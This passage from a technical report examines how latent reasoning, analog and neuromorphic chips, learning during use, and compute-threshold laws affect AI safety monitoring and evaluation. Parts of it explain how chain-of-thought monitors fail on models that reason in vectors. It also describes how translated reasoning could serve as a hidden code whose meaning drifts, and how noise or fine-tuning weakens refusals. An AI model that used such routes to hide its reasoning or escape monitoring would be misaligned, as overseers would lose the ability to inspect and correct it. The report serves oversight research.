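Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated their translator on three Claude models, all of which can reason in text, so the results don't show that it would work on a model like Coconut. In one respect Coconut should be easy to study, because its unwritten thoughts are vectors that always pass through the same place. A researcher could train a translator on them, or try the logit lens, which shows which tokens the model would predict if an intermediate vector were its final one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens as a possible way to read such thoughts, but leave open whether it would make them understandable.

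Coconut's vectors are likely to be hard to interpret. An ordinary model's final vector has to predict the next word, so it stays closely tied to language. Coconut trains each vector to be useful to the next step, whether or not it resembles any word. A lens might reveal a familiar number or name in the vector but miss the rest of its contents.

Engels and colleagues argue that they can often understand the vectors DiffusionGemma passes between steps, which is somewhat encouraging. Sheffield and colleagues consider that work worthwhile, but they doubt such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expect the methods to become less effective as models grow.

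They also describe how translation could mislead people. A developer could put the translator inside the model's reasoning, so that each step's vector becomes text and the text becomes a vector again. The model would then appear to think in words. But if the text were long enough to reconstruct the vector almost perfectly, it could act as a code, and further training could change what the code meant while the words still looked normal. The Redwood measure therefore counts such a model as deep.

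Chain-of-thought monitoring therefore fails on a model that uses Coconut's method for all its reasoning. Translating that reasoning into text is a plausible fix, but someone would first have to show that it works on such a model.

### Is latent reasoning likely to win?

Latent reasoning may never become common, because it is hard to train. An ordinary transformer learns from text that already exists, so it can train on every position at once. Coconut has to compute its latent thoughts one after another, which makes training slow, as it was for the recurrent networks that preceded Mamba. Developers also have no examples of good vector-valued thoughts for models to imitate, whereas people have written out many worked solutions in text. So far, developers have mostly improved reasoning by having models write more of it, and the depth of openly available models has grown only slowly.

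The lack of examples may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in vectors by starting with easy problems and gradually making them harder. The models saw only the correct final answers, but did as well as or better than models also trained on the intermediate steps. The tasks were adding long numbers, working out whether two points in a network are connected, and deciding whether a count is odd or even (parity). These are far simpler than the work people give leading models, and the method doesn't make the thoughts any less sequential.

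Looped models avoid much of the training problem. Unless the loops share stored attention data, a looped model can still train on all positions of a text at once, and it can still learn from written reasoning. Hashim explains that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Companies therefore seem more likely to gradually add loops than to switch suddenly to Coconut, and the gradual change would be harder to notice from outside. Some researchers object even to small steps, because they want a firm norm that no company gives up readable reasoning for better performance.

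Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. If a model's architecture is secret, they suggest reporting its depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki similarly compared Astra to GPT-4, but GPT-4's architecture is also secret, so outsiders can't turn "within a factor of two" into a number.

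## Analog chips, where the weights are physical quantities

An analog chip can run the same model as a GPU, but it multiplies with electric currents or light, so its results are slightly wrong and differ from chip to chip. In the main demonstrations on real hardware, developers trained the model digitally and then copied its weights onto the chip. Safety researchers could study the digital original with their existing tools, but they would also need to know how closely each chip matches it.

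### Multiplying with voltages and currents

Most analog AI chips contain grids of wires called crossbars. Wherever a row wire meets a column wire, a tiny device joins them, and its conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a weight. To multiply a vector by the weights, the chip applies a voltage to each row. The current through each device is its conductance times its row's voltage, and the currents that flow into the same column add up. The total on column $j$ is

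$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij},$$

which is one entry of the matrix product. The whole grid does this at once, and the weights never have to move.

Suppose the two rows of a small crossbar are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and its four devices have conductances of 10, 30, 20 and 5 microsiemens. The currents are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10 & 30\\ 20 & 5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.0 & 6.5\end{pmatrix}\ \text{microamps}.$$

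If each device is off by 3 or 4%, the same voltages might give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10.3 & 28.8\\ 19.2 & 5.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.98 & 6.28\end{pmatrix}\ \text{microamps}.$$

The errors in the first column nearly cancel, while the second column comes out 3.4% low. Conductance can't be negative, so chips usually represent a signed weight with a pair of devices and subtract one column's current from the other's. If these two columns formed such a pair, the result would be 2.30 instead of 2.50, an error of 8%.

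An error like this makes no difference when one token scores far higher than the others, but it could matter for a borderline request, where "Sure" and "Sorry" have almost equal scores.

### Errors in writing, reading and keeping weights

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), a study led by IBM, describes several sources of noise. To write a weight, the chip adjusts a device's conductance towards the target, checks it and repeats, and the small error that remains is programming noise. Read noise is a random fluctuation each time the chip uses the weight. Conductance can also drift over time, especially in phase-change memory, which stores a value as the fraction of a tiny piece of material that is crystalline.

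| Source of error | When the error changes | Assumption it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | Each time somebody writes the weights | All copies are identical |
| Read noise | At every multiplication | Runs are repeatable |
| Drift | Gradually after programming | Weights stay fixed between test and use |

Programming noise is the main source of noise in the IBM phase-change chip that Büchel and colleagues modeled. Two such chips loaded from the same file therefore run slightly different models.

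Conductance in phase-change memory falls roughly as a power of the time since programming, so drift is fast at first and then slows. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a device would lose about 43% of its conductance between the first second and the end of the first day, and about a quarter of the rest over the next year. A chip can correct a uniform decline by scaling up its outputs, but devices drift at different rates. It would make sense to test a chip after it has settled for a day, then retest it at increasingly long intervals.

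### Small networks on real chips

The newest chip, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, stores weights in stacked layers of flash memory. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues report in *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) that it can hold 24 million weights, each set to one of 16 conductance levels. They tested it with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights, using the chip for the weight multiplications and software for everything else. The network got 95.96% right on a test with ten kinds of object, compared with 96.39% entirely in software. On a harder test with 100 kinds, it got 76.57% instead of 79.8%, a loss more than seven times as large.

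The chip stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 12 times as many as the densest earlier chip in the team's comparison. At that density, a language model with 8 billion weights would need about 16 square centimetres of silicon. Nobody has yet built an analog chip with that capacity, but researchers including IBM's Geoffrey Burr have run ALBERT, a small transformer, on an earlier analog chip.

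Microsoft's optical computer is far smaller. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow et al., 2025) describes a device in which 16 tiny lights represent the inputs. The light passes through pixels that dim it according to the weights, and sensors add up what arrives. The device holds 256 weights at a time, or 4,096 in total if it runs 16 blocks one after another, and can recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The signal travels around a loop, taking about 20 nanoseconds each time, until it stops changing. This repetition also counteracts some of the noise. The claim that this approach could be over 100 times as efficient as leading GPUs is a projection.

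The optical computer suits models that run the same layer repeatedly, and Kalinin and colleagues hope to use it for reasoning models of this kind. If such hardware became practical, it would make these models more efficient to run and so encourage developers to build models that reason without writing their steps down, which chain-of-thought monitors can't read.

### Language models in simulation

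Results for modern language models come from simulations, because the models are too big for the chips. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (March 2026) noted that such studies had been limited to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical mixture-of-experts model has.

Büchel and colleagues simulated the noise of IBM's chip on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. They then trained an adapted copy to imitate the original while adding random noise to the copy's weights and clipping the largest ones. This took 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of what the original had trained on.

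| Version of Phi-3-mini | Average of nine ability tests | School mathematics | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| Original with noise | 62.0% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 11.4% |
| Adapted | 68.4% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 16.0% |
| Adapted with noise | 66.2% | 71.4% | 80.7% | 16.5% |

Noise made the original Phi-3 model less likely to refuse requests, harmful or not. In a small Llama model, however, refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 77.0% to 79.1%. Adaptation largely protected Phi-3's refusals, but the adapted version is a new model with its own weights. Safety researchers would have to test and study it separately, because results for the original might not apply.

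In these simulations, digital circuits compute attention. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes circuits that compute attention in analog too, storing information about the last 1,024 tokens as electric charge. In simulation, a version of GPT-2 adapted to the design performed about as well as the original. The team estimates that attention would use up to 100,000 times less energy than on a GPU and run up to 100 times faster.

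The charge leaks away, so the model's memory depends partly on how fast the chip runs. In the silicon version, a stored signal falls to about 37% after 5 milliseconds. The oldest of the 1,024 tokens would keep about 81% of its signal if the chip took 1 microsecond per token, but about 36% if it took 5. Safety test results from one speed might not hold when the same chip runs at another.

### Working from a digital master copy

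When developers train a model digitally, interpretability researchers can do most of their work on the digital copy, using ordinary GPUs and unchanged methods. They would still have to check that their findings hold on the analog chips. A probe for deception, for example, might give different readings once noise has shifted the activations. Büchel and colleagues measured abilities and refusals under noise, but those results don't show how well a probe would transfer.

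Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a chip behaves like its master copy, because the two could get different questions wrong. Kalinin and colleagues compared individual answers and found that the optical computer gave the same label as its digital twin, a detailed simulation of the device, for 99.8% of images. If a chip generating text chose a different token from the master copy at the same 0.2% rate, only about 14% of 1,000-token answers would match exactly. Most of the differences might be harmless changes of wording, but a check could no longer work by re-running a computation and requiring identical output.

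Some designs also make activations harder to read. Many analog chips convert each column's current back into a digital number, which a monitor could record. In the design by Leroux and colleagues, attention scores pass from one analog circuit to the next as pulses, so the chip never digitizes the attention weights. A researcher could calculate them from the master copy, but the results would be the intended values, which may differ from the ones the chip actually produced.

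Read noise makes activation patching harder because the method depends on comparing two runs. If patching shifts an output by half as much as the output typically varies between identical runs, researchers would need about 32 runs with the patch and 32 without it before the shift was twice the uncertainty in the comparison. They can avoid the noise by patching the master copy, unless they suspect that the chip itself is the problem.

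In that case, they could estimate the chip's actual weights. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, describe how to do this by feeding many inputs $x_b$ to a crossbar, measuring the outputs $\tilde{y}_b$, and finding the conductances that fit best:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_b \lVert G x_b - \tilde{y}_b\rVert.$$

The method requires detailed access to the chip's internal signals, and researchers may have to repeat it as the weights drift.

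A master copy also makes a faulty model easier to repair. The developer can correct the master copy and write the new weights to every chip, although each chip will then have new programming errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in memory computing using low rank adapters* describes a method that avoids rewriting the chips by leaving the analog weights fixed and training small add-on modules that change the model's behaviour.

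### How many chips to test

Testers would have to sample analog chips as well as prompts. Büchel and colleagues repeated each noisy test with ten random sets of errors, much like testing ten freshly programmed chips, and found the repetition crucial for meaningful comparisons. The original Phi-3 refused an average of 73.3% of harmful prompts, and the rate varied by 6.7 points around that average. If the results followed a bell curve with that spread, the model would refuse fewer than 65% of harmful prompts on about one chip in ten.

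Finding rare bad chips would take a much larger sample. Suppose a company programs 10,000 chips, and testers pick 300 at random and find nothing wrong. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips are bad, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Almost 100 of the 10,000 chips could still be bad.

The company could reduce testing by running a short set of prompts on every chip, comparing the token probabilities with the master copy's, and running the full safety tests only on a sample of chips. It would have to repeat the short check after reprogramming a chip and as the chip's weights drifted. Grading answers therefore still works after adaptation, at least in simulation, but it requires more testing.

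### When noise helps

Noise can make a model harder to attack. Lammie and colleagues tested this on an IBM phase-change chip running an image-recognition network. They used three methods, one of which changes a single pixel, to create adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. All three methods succeeded less often on the chip than on digital versions of the network, including one with 4-bit weights. But the chip was also less accurate on ordinary images, getting 84.3% right compared with 88.4% for the original network.

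The team then gave the attacker full access to the chip, including measurements of its internal signals. The resulting attacks worked better than ones prepared on a simulation of the chip, but not as well as attacks on the 4-bit digital version. In further simulations, noise added to a crossbar's output gave more protection than noise in the weights when both reduced accuracy by the same amount.

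Lammie and colleagues point out that an adversarial input made for one chip is specific to that chip, so an attacker can't easily reuse it against thousands of others. This also makes safety testing harder, because an attack that fails on the tester's chip might work on a customer's.

Relying on noise to protect a chatbot would be a mistake. The only language model in the study was a simulated one with 125 million parameters, which classified whether one sentence followed from another. In the later Phi-3 simulations, noise made the model comply with more harmful requests even without an attack. Lammie and colleagues also expect the protection to shrink as engineers make the devices more precise.

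### Mortal computation

All of this assumes that a master copy exists. In 2022, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described machines that might not have one. They would learn on their own analog hardware and use its quirks, including ones that nobody had measured. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton as saying that such weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance". For example, weights that compensate for a device that reads 4% low would increase the error on a chip where the same device reads 4% high. Hinton called this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

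In a lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to run exactly the same model on different machines. An analog machine that learned to work with its own imperfections could use very little power.

An auditor would have to examine each of these machines separately. Researchers could still use activation patching on one machine, but the circuit they found might not exist in another. Investigators would have no archived copy of the model from before an accident, and the machine might have changed since.

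How serious this is depends on what mortal computation turns out to be. Kleiner finds two possible meanings in Hinton's paper. Mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that outsiders don't fully know, in which case engineers with enough measurements could reconstruct it in software. Or it could depend on physical behaviour that is beyond ordinary digital computation, in which case a software copy might never be exact. An approximate copy could still be good enough for many audits, but someone would have to show that it behaved like the original machine.

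Stealing weights learned on a particular analog machine would be much less useful than stealing digital weights, because the thief would also need that machine or an accurate model of its quirks. The thief could instead train another machine to imitate the first one's answers, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". But an analog chip programmed from a master copy gives little extra protection, because the thief can steal the master copy.

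Recalling a faulty model would be easier because destroying the machine would destroy the only copy, and a dangerous model couldn't simply copy itself to another computer. But fixing the fault while keeping the machines in use would be harder, because the developer couldn't send them all the same new weights. The developer would have to retrain each machine separately and then test it.

Hinton gives strong reasons to doubt that mortal computation will match digital AI. Thousands of identical digital copies can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what the others learned. Mortal machines can't do this, because the same change would have a different effect on each one. Digital models can also learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to an error. Hinton says backpropagation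 scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

Backpropagation needs an exact description of the computation, which we don't have for a machine with unknown quirks. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm as an alternative that doesn't need this description. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) tested it on handwritten digits and film reviews, tiny problems compared with training a language model.

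Analog engineers are mostly moving away from mortal computation. Büchel and colleagues train models to tolerate the errors of any chip, so that the same weights work on all of them, and they call analog hardware "rather unsuitable for training". A middle option is to train a model digitally and then fine-tune it on the chip. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) simulates this with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, with both the original weights and a small set of newly learned ones in analog arrays. The developer would still have a master copy of the original weights, but the new ones could come to depend on the errors of the chip they were trained on.

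## Brain-inspired chips and models that learn while in use

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain. They keep memory next to computation, and many compute only when a signal arrives. Some can also change a model's weights while people are using it. These features affect safety tools very differently, although people who write about regulation often treat them as one. The language models that engineers have run on these chips so far have fixed weights, and testers and interpretability researchers lose little when a model moves to such a chip. Old test results become unreliable if a model keeps learning, whatever kind of chip it runs on.

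### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary network, a neuron outputs a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron builds up charge over time and sends a brief signal, a spike, when the charge reaches a threshold. The most common simple version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give an equation for it. If the charge resets to zero after a spike, the equation is

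$$v_{t+1} = \lambda(1-s_t)\,v_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_t \ge V_{\text{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_t$ is the charge at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, $\lambda$ is the share of the charge that remains from one step to the next, and $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold. When the neuron spikes, $s_t$ is 1, which removes the old charge. The table shows a neuron with $\lambda = 0.8$, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4.

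| Step | Charge left from before | Input | New charge | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.72 | No |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.98 | No |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 1.18 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |

This neuron spikes every fourth step. With an input of 0.6 it would spike every second step, and with 0.15 it would never spike, because the charge would level off at 0.75. The timing of inputs also matters. Two inputs of 0.6 in a row cause a spike, but if they arrive four steps apart, most of the first has leaked away before the second arrives, and the charge reaches only 0.85.

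### Chips that respond to events

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cores message each other only when a neuron has a nonzero value to send. If 90% of a layer's inputs are zero, an ideal chip of this kind does a tenth of the work.

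Scattered zeros save a GPU much less work, as the weight-sparse models showed. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that GPU memory is designed to deliver long unbroken stretches of data, but scattered nonzero values require weights from scattered locations.

Loihi 2 is a digital chip that calculates with integers and keeps its cores in step with a shared clock count. Two Loihi 2 chips with the same weights and input should therefore give the same output, unlike the analog chips that add noise to every multiplication.

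The largest brain-inspired systems include Intel's Hala Point and China's Darwin Monkey. Intel says Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, with up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons and draws about 2,000 watts, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### The case that regulation will miss them

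*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic systems escape three of the main controls regulators use.

The first tool is the compute threshold. Kashif and colleagues point out that neuromorphic chips compute through sparse spikes rather than a steady stream of floating-point operations. A capable system could therefore use very few FLOP, and they call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to it.

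Regulators also rely on inspecting a model's weights. The EU AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation of how a high-risk system works. A chip that adjusts its weights as it runs has no fixed version to document, so an audit goes out of date. Kashif and colleagues add that tiny differences in weights can change how a whole network behaves, which makes experiments hard to reproduce.

The remaining regulatory tool is data governance, under which the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training data. This requirement assumes that training happens separately from use. A device that learns from whatever its sensors pick up has no separate training dataset, so it is hard to trace who consented to the use of their data or where a bias came from.

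### The NorthPole example

Kashif and colleagues' main example is NorthPole, a research chip from IBM. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, using 4-bit integers for its weights and activations, and produced 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts. IBM's researchers reported in 2024 that this was about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100 GPU produced. Kashif and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that rules based on FLOP can't account for such gains.

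The comparison favors NorthPole, which was serving 28 requests at once while the H100 served only one. A GPU serving a single request spends most of its time waiting for data, so the difference would probably be much smaller if both chips were busy.

More importantly, all three levers still apply to NorthPole. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital chip that runs ordinary transformers and loads their weights when it starts up. The chip resembles the brain mainly in keeping memory beside the processors. Generating a token with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations on either a GPU or NorthPole, but NorthPole uses less energy. Compute thresholds also concern training, while NorthPole is built to run models trained elsewhere. IBM used eight H100s even to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter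 model for the chip's lower precision.

Testers would lose almost nothing by moving to this hardware. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 across 19 benchmarks on NorthPole, compared with 56.4 for the original. The model also accepts requests through a standard chat interface, so existing test programs can send it prompts. But the benchmarks mostly measured ability, so testers would have to check the rounded model's refusals separately.

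Interpretability researchers could study the same rounded model on a GPU. Reading activations from the chip itself would be harder, because most of them never leave it. But the vectors that a probe usually reads do leave it, because IBM spread the 8-billion-parameter model over 84 cards and put the attention and MLP parts of each layer on separate cards. Cards in the same server pass these vectors directly to each other, so engineers would probably have to change the software to capture a copy.

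### Language models that use spikes

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, does use spikes. Its two versions have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues made both by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and trained them on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They report that the models performed comparably to open transformers after about 150 billion tokens of further training, roughly 2% of what a similar model would need from scratch.

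Its neurons are simpler than the one in the table above. They have no leak and convert each activation into a whole number of spikes in a single step. An activation that rounds to 5 becomes five spikes or, in another of the team's codes, the binary pattern 101. A GPU skips the spikes and uses the number 5. A neuromorphic chip could process the spikes one at a time and ignore the empty slots, about 69% of the total.

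SpikingBrain's spike counts contain the same information as its spikes, so researchers can study the model on a GPU and treat the counts as ordinary activations. The changes to its attention layers matter more than the spikes. The smaller model alternates between linear attention, which keeps a running state like a recurrent model's, and attention limited to nearby text. The larger one is also a mixture of experts. Someone tracing a circuit in SpikingBrain would therefore face the same problems as in recurrent and sparse models.

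The team's newer model, described in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), has 5 billion parameters. The team converted it from Qwen3-4B using NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and it kept over 95% of the original's average score. Encoding its activations as spikes lowered the score by another 0.69%. The team estimates from a simulation that a neuromorphic chip would use about 47% less power than a conventional design. Retraining may also have changed the model's refusals.

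Some methods don't require retraining. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) re-encoded the activations of existing Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters as spikes. They report results on a par with the best ordinary 4-bit versions of those models.

Only much smaller language models have run on an event-driven chip. Abreu and colleagues put a 370-million-parameter model on 24 Loihi 2 chips, except for the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each of its weights is minus one, zero or one, times a scaling factor, and it uses a recurrent state instead of attention. It averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. Guessing would score about 33%. The team measured these scores on a GPU that simulated the chip's arithmetic, and reports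 that the real chip closely matched the simulation.

On the chips, the model generated 41.5 tokens per second, almost three times as many as similar-sized transformers on a small GPU for portable devices, and used about half the energy per token. At the same number of parameters per chip, Hala Point could hold at most about 18 billion parameters.

Richter and colleagues later trained the same model to set most of its activations to zero. This removed 76% of its arithmetic and lowered its average score on four of the tests from 41.9% to 39.7%. For a version with 2.7 billion parameters, removing about 62% of the arithmetic lowered the average from 50.6% to 48.5%. They project that the change would make the smaller model generate text 5.4 times as fast on Loihi 2, but they have not run the new version on the chip.

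### Explaining networks that depend on timing

Networks that use the timing of spikes are harder to interpret than SpikingBrain. Kashif and colleagues doubt that people could make sense of a heatmap of such a network's attention, because it would have to combine spikes from millions of neurons over millionths of a second. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) also calls interpretability for spiking networks "exceedingly difficult".

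Researchers have already made such heatmaps for small networks. In *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, Kim and Panda (2021) highlighted the neurons whose spikes came closest together. This gave them a map for each time step, showing the important parts of an image. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* notes that Kim and Panda's method works only on convolutional layers, a type used mostly for images.

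Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, combined spike times with the network's weights to explain its decisions about data that change over time, such as sensor readings. Their explanations improved when they also accounted for neurons that didn't spike. A silent neuron can affect the result too, and a tool that records only spikes would miss that effect.

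Spikes can make one kind of explanation easier. Since a neuron either fires or doesn't, a researcher can write a small network as a set of true-or-false statements and give it to a logic solver. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier did this in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The solver found sets of pixels that were enough to explain each answer, with a guarantee that no pixel in the set was completely irrelevant. SHAP, a popular explanation method, doesn't guarantee this. Logic problems like this can become much harder as a network grows, so success with digits is weak evidence that the method would work on a language model.

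*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), the most detailed recent study, borrows its methods from neuroscience. The researchers recorded spikes from an image network with 11.2 million parameters as it processed 10,000 pictures. For each neuron, they found the group of neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same time. A neuron reliably indicated what was in the picture only when many members of its group fired together, which seldom happened. Noise and adversarial changes to the pictures disrupted these patterns, so a monitor might be able to detect tampering by checking for such disruptions. The researchers identified the groups from correlations and have not yet tested them with interventions such as activation patching.

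Probes and patching therefore carry over to language models whose spikes only encode ordinary activations. Researchers have adapted several tools for networks that depend on spike timing, but have demonstrated them mainly on small networks that classify images or sensor data.

### Weights that change in use

Spiking and learning in use are separate properties. BrainChip's Akida, a digital spiking chip for wearables and other small devices, supports on-chip learning, while the language model on Loihi 2 ran with fixed weights.

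| | Weights stay fixed in use | Weights change in use |
|---|---|---|
| No spikes | Transformers on GPUs or NorthPole | A model that keeps training on GPUs |
| Spikes or event-driven computation | SpikingBrain, the Loihi 2 language model | Akida with learning switched on |

A common learning rule for spiking networks is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If the receiving neuron fires $\Delta t$ after the sending one, a standard form of the rule changes the weight by

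$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0\\ -A_-\,e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest possible changes and $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect fades. With $A_+ = 0.01$ and $\tau$ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 5 milliseconds adds about 0.0078 to the weight and a gap of 40 adds about 0.0014. A chip can apply this rule at each connection without any information from the rest of the network, which saves energy. But nothing in the formula depends on whether the network's output was correct or safe.

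Any learning during use undermines a one-time evaluation, whatever the learning rule. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. They can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3% of similar requests, but only while its weights stay the same. Now suppose the model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and one harmful request scores 0.5. If each conversation with a user lowers that score by 0.002, the model would start to comply after about 250 conversations. Copies of the model would also diverge as they learn from different users. If 10,000 devices shipped with the same tested model, after a month each would be running a different version that nobody had tested.

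The same problem arises on ordinary chips. In late 2024, Google researchers described Titans, a language model design that updates the weights of a small memory network as it reads. Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened models' safety, though less. A model that learns from its users could similarly lose some of its safety training without anyone intending it.

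The damage to evaluation depends on how long the changes last. If a developer discards them after each conversation, every new conversation starts from the tested weights, and testers can cover the learning by including long conversations in their tests. If the changes persist, the developer could let a separate copy learn, test it, and only then release it. Evaluation would survive with this adjustment, although the model would adapt to its users more slowly.

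### Keeping watch on a model that learns

Kashif and colleagues propose that chips report how many of their weights have changed. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule updates a connection, so a chip could regularly publish the ratio

$$\frac{\text{weights changed during the period}}{\text{all weights}}.$$

A sudden rise would suggest that the model was adapting quickly or that someone had tampered with it, and an operator could then restrict the model. The chip would not have to expose the weights themselves.

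This would be useful as an alarm but not as a safety test, because the ratio ignores how large the changes are and what they do. On a chip with 120 million connections, a limit of 0.1% would allow 120,000 changes in each period, which might alter an important behaviour. But a harmless adjustment to a noisy sensor could exceed the limit.

On a digital chip, the weights are still numbers in memory. If the manufacturer provides a way to read them, an operator can save a copy every night, run the safety tests on it and restore an older version if the copy fails. Kashif and colleagues' view that such records are inherently difficult to make applies much more to analog chips, where reading a weight adds noise.

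They also suggest that regulators look at energy per answer instead of FLOP. This would be a poor measure of danger because, by the figures they cite, NorthPole uses far less energy per token than an H100, yet a model that can help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous on both chips.

The energy proposal builds on *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a set of benchmarks for comparing neuromorphic systems fairly. Kashif and colleagues describe it as covering tasks from recognising digits to continual learning, and reporting accuracy, delay, power and energy per input. A dangerous model could do very well on all of these measures, so regulators would still need tests of refusals and harmful abilities.

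### Which of the gaps exist today

Compute thresholds would have a real gap only if a future developer trained a very large model on event-driven chips and the law's definition of an operation left out spikes. In 2024, Renner and colleagues ran backpropagation on a neuromorphic chip, but only to recognise simple images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. SpikingBrain's developers trained it on GPUs, where a regulator can count the operations as usual. Compute thresholds were never meant for low-compute devices such as spiking heart monitors, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply based on what a system does.

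The gaps in weight inspection and data governance already exist in any device that keeps learning after someone buys it. For now, these devices are mostly small, specialised systems, and a manufacturer can close both gaps by switching learning off. The gaps would become much more serious if a company let a widely used chatbot learn permanently from its users, which could happen on GPUs, without brain-inspired chips.

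Kashif and colleagues recommend that regulators classify systems by how easy they are to govern, including whether their weights stay fixed. That is a better criterion than whether a chip is neuromorphic, which would include NorthPole and exclude the chatbot.

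## Laws that measure AI models by training computation

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to pick out the AI models that need the closest attention, and these thresholds work well for today's brain-inspired systems. But a threshold can fail as a proxy for danger if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, which is already happening on ordinary GPUs. It can also fail if training involves no operations of the kind the law counts, though that would take a large model trained on very unusual chips, and nobody has built one.

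### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting on 2 August 2026. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote many parts of the Act in July 2026 but didn't change this threshold.

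California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times as high. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

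New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After amendments in March 2026, it defines a frontier model much as California does (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act lists development among the activities it regulates, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026).

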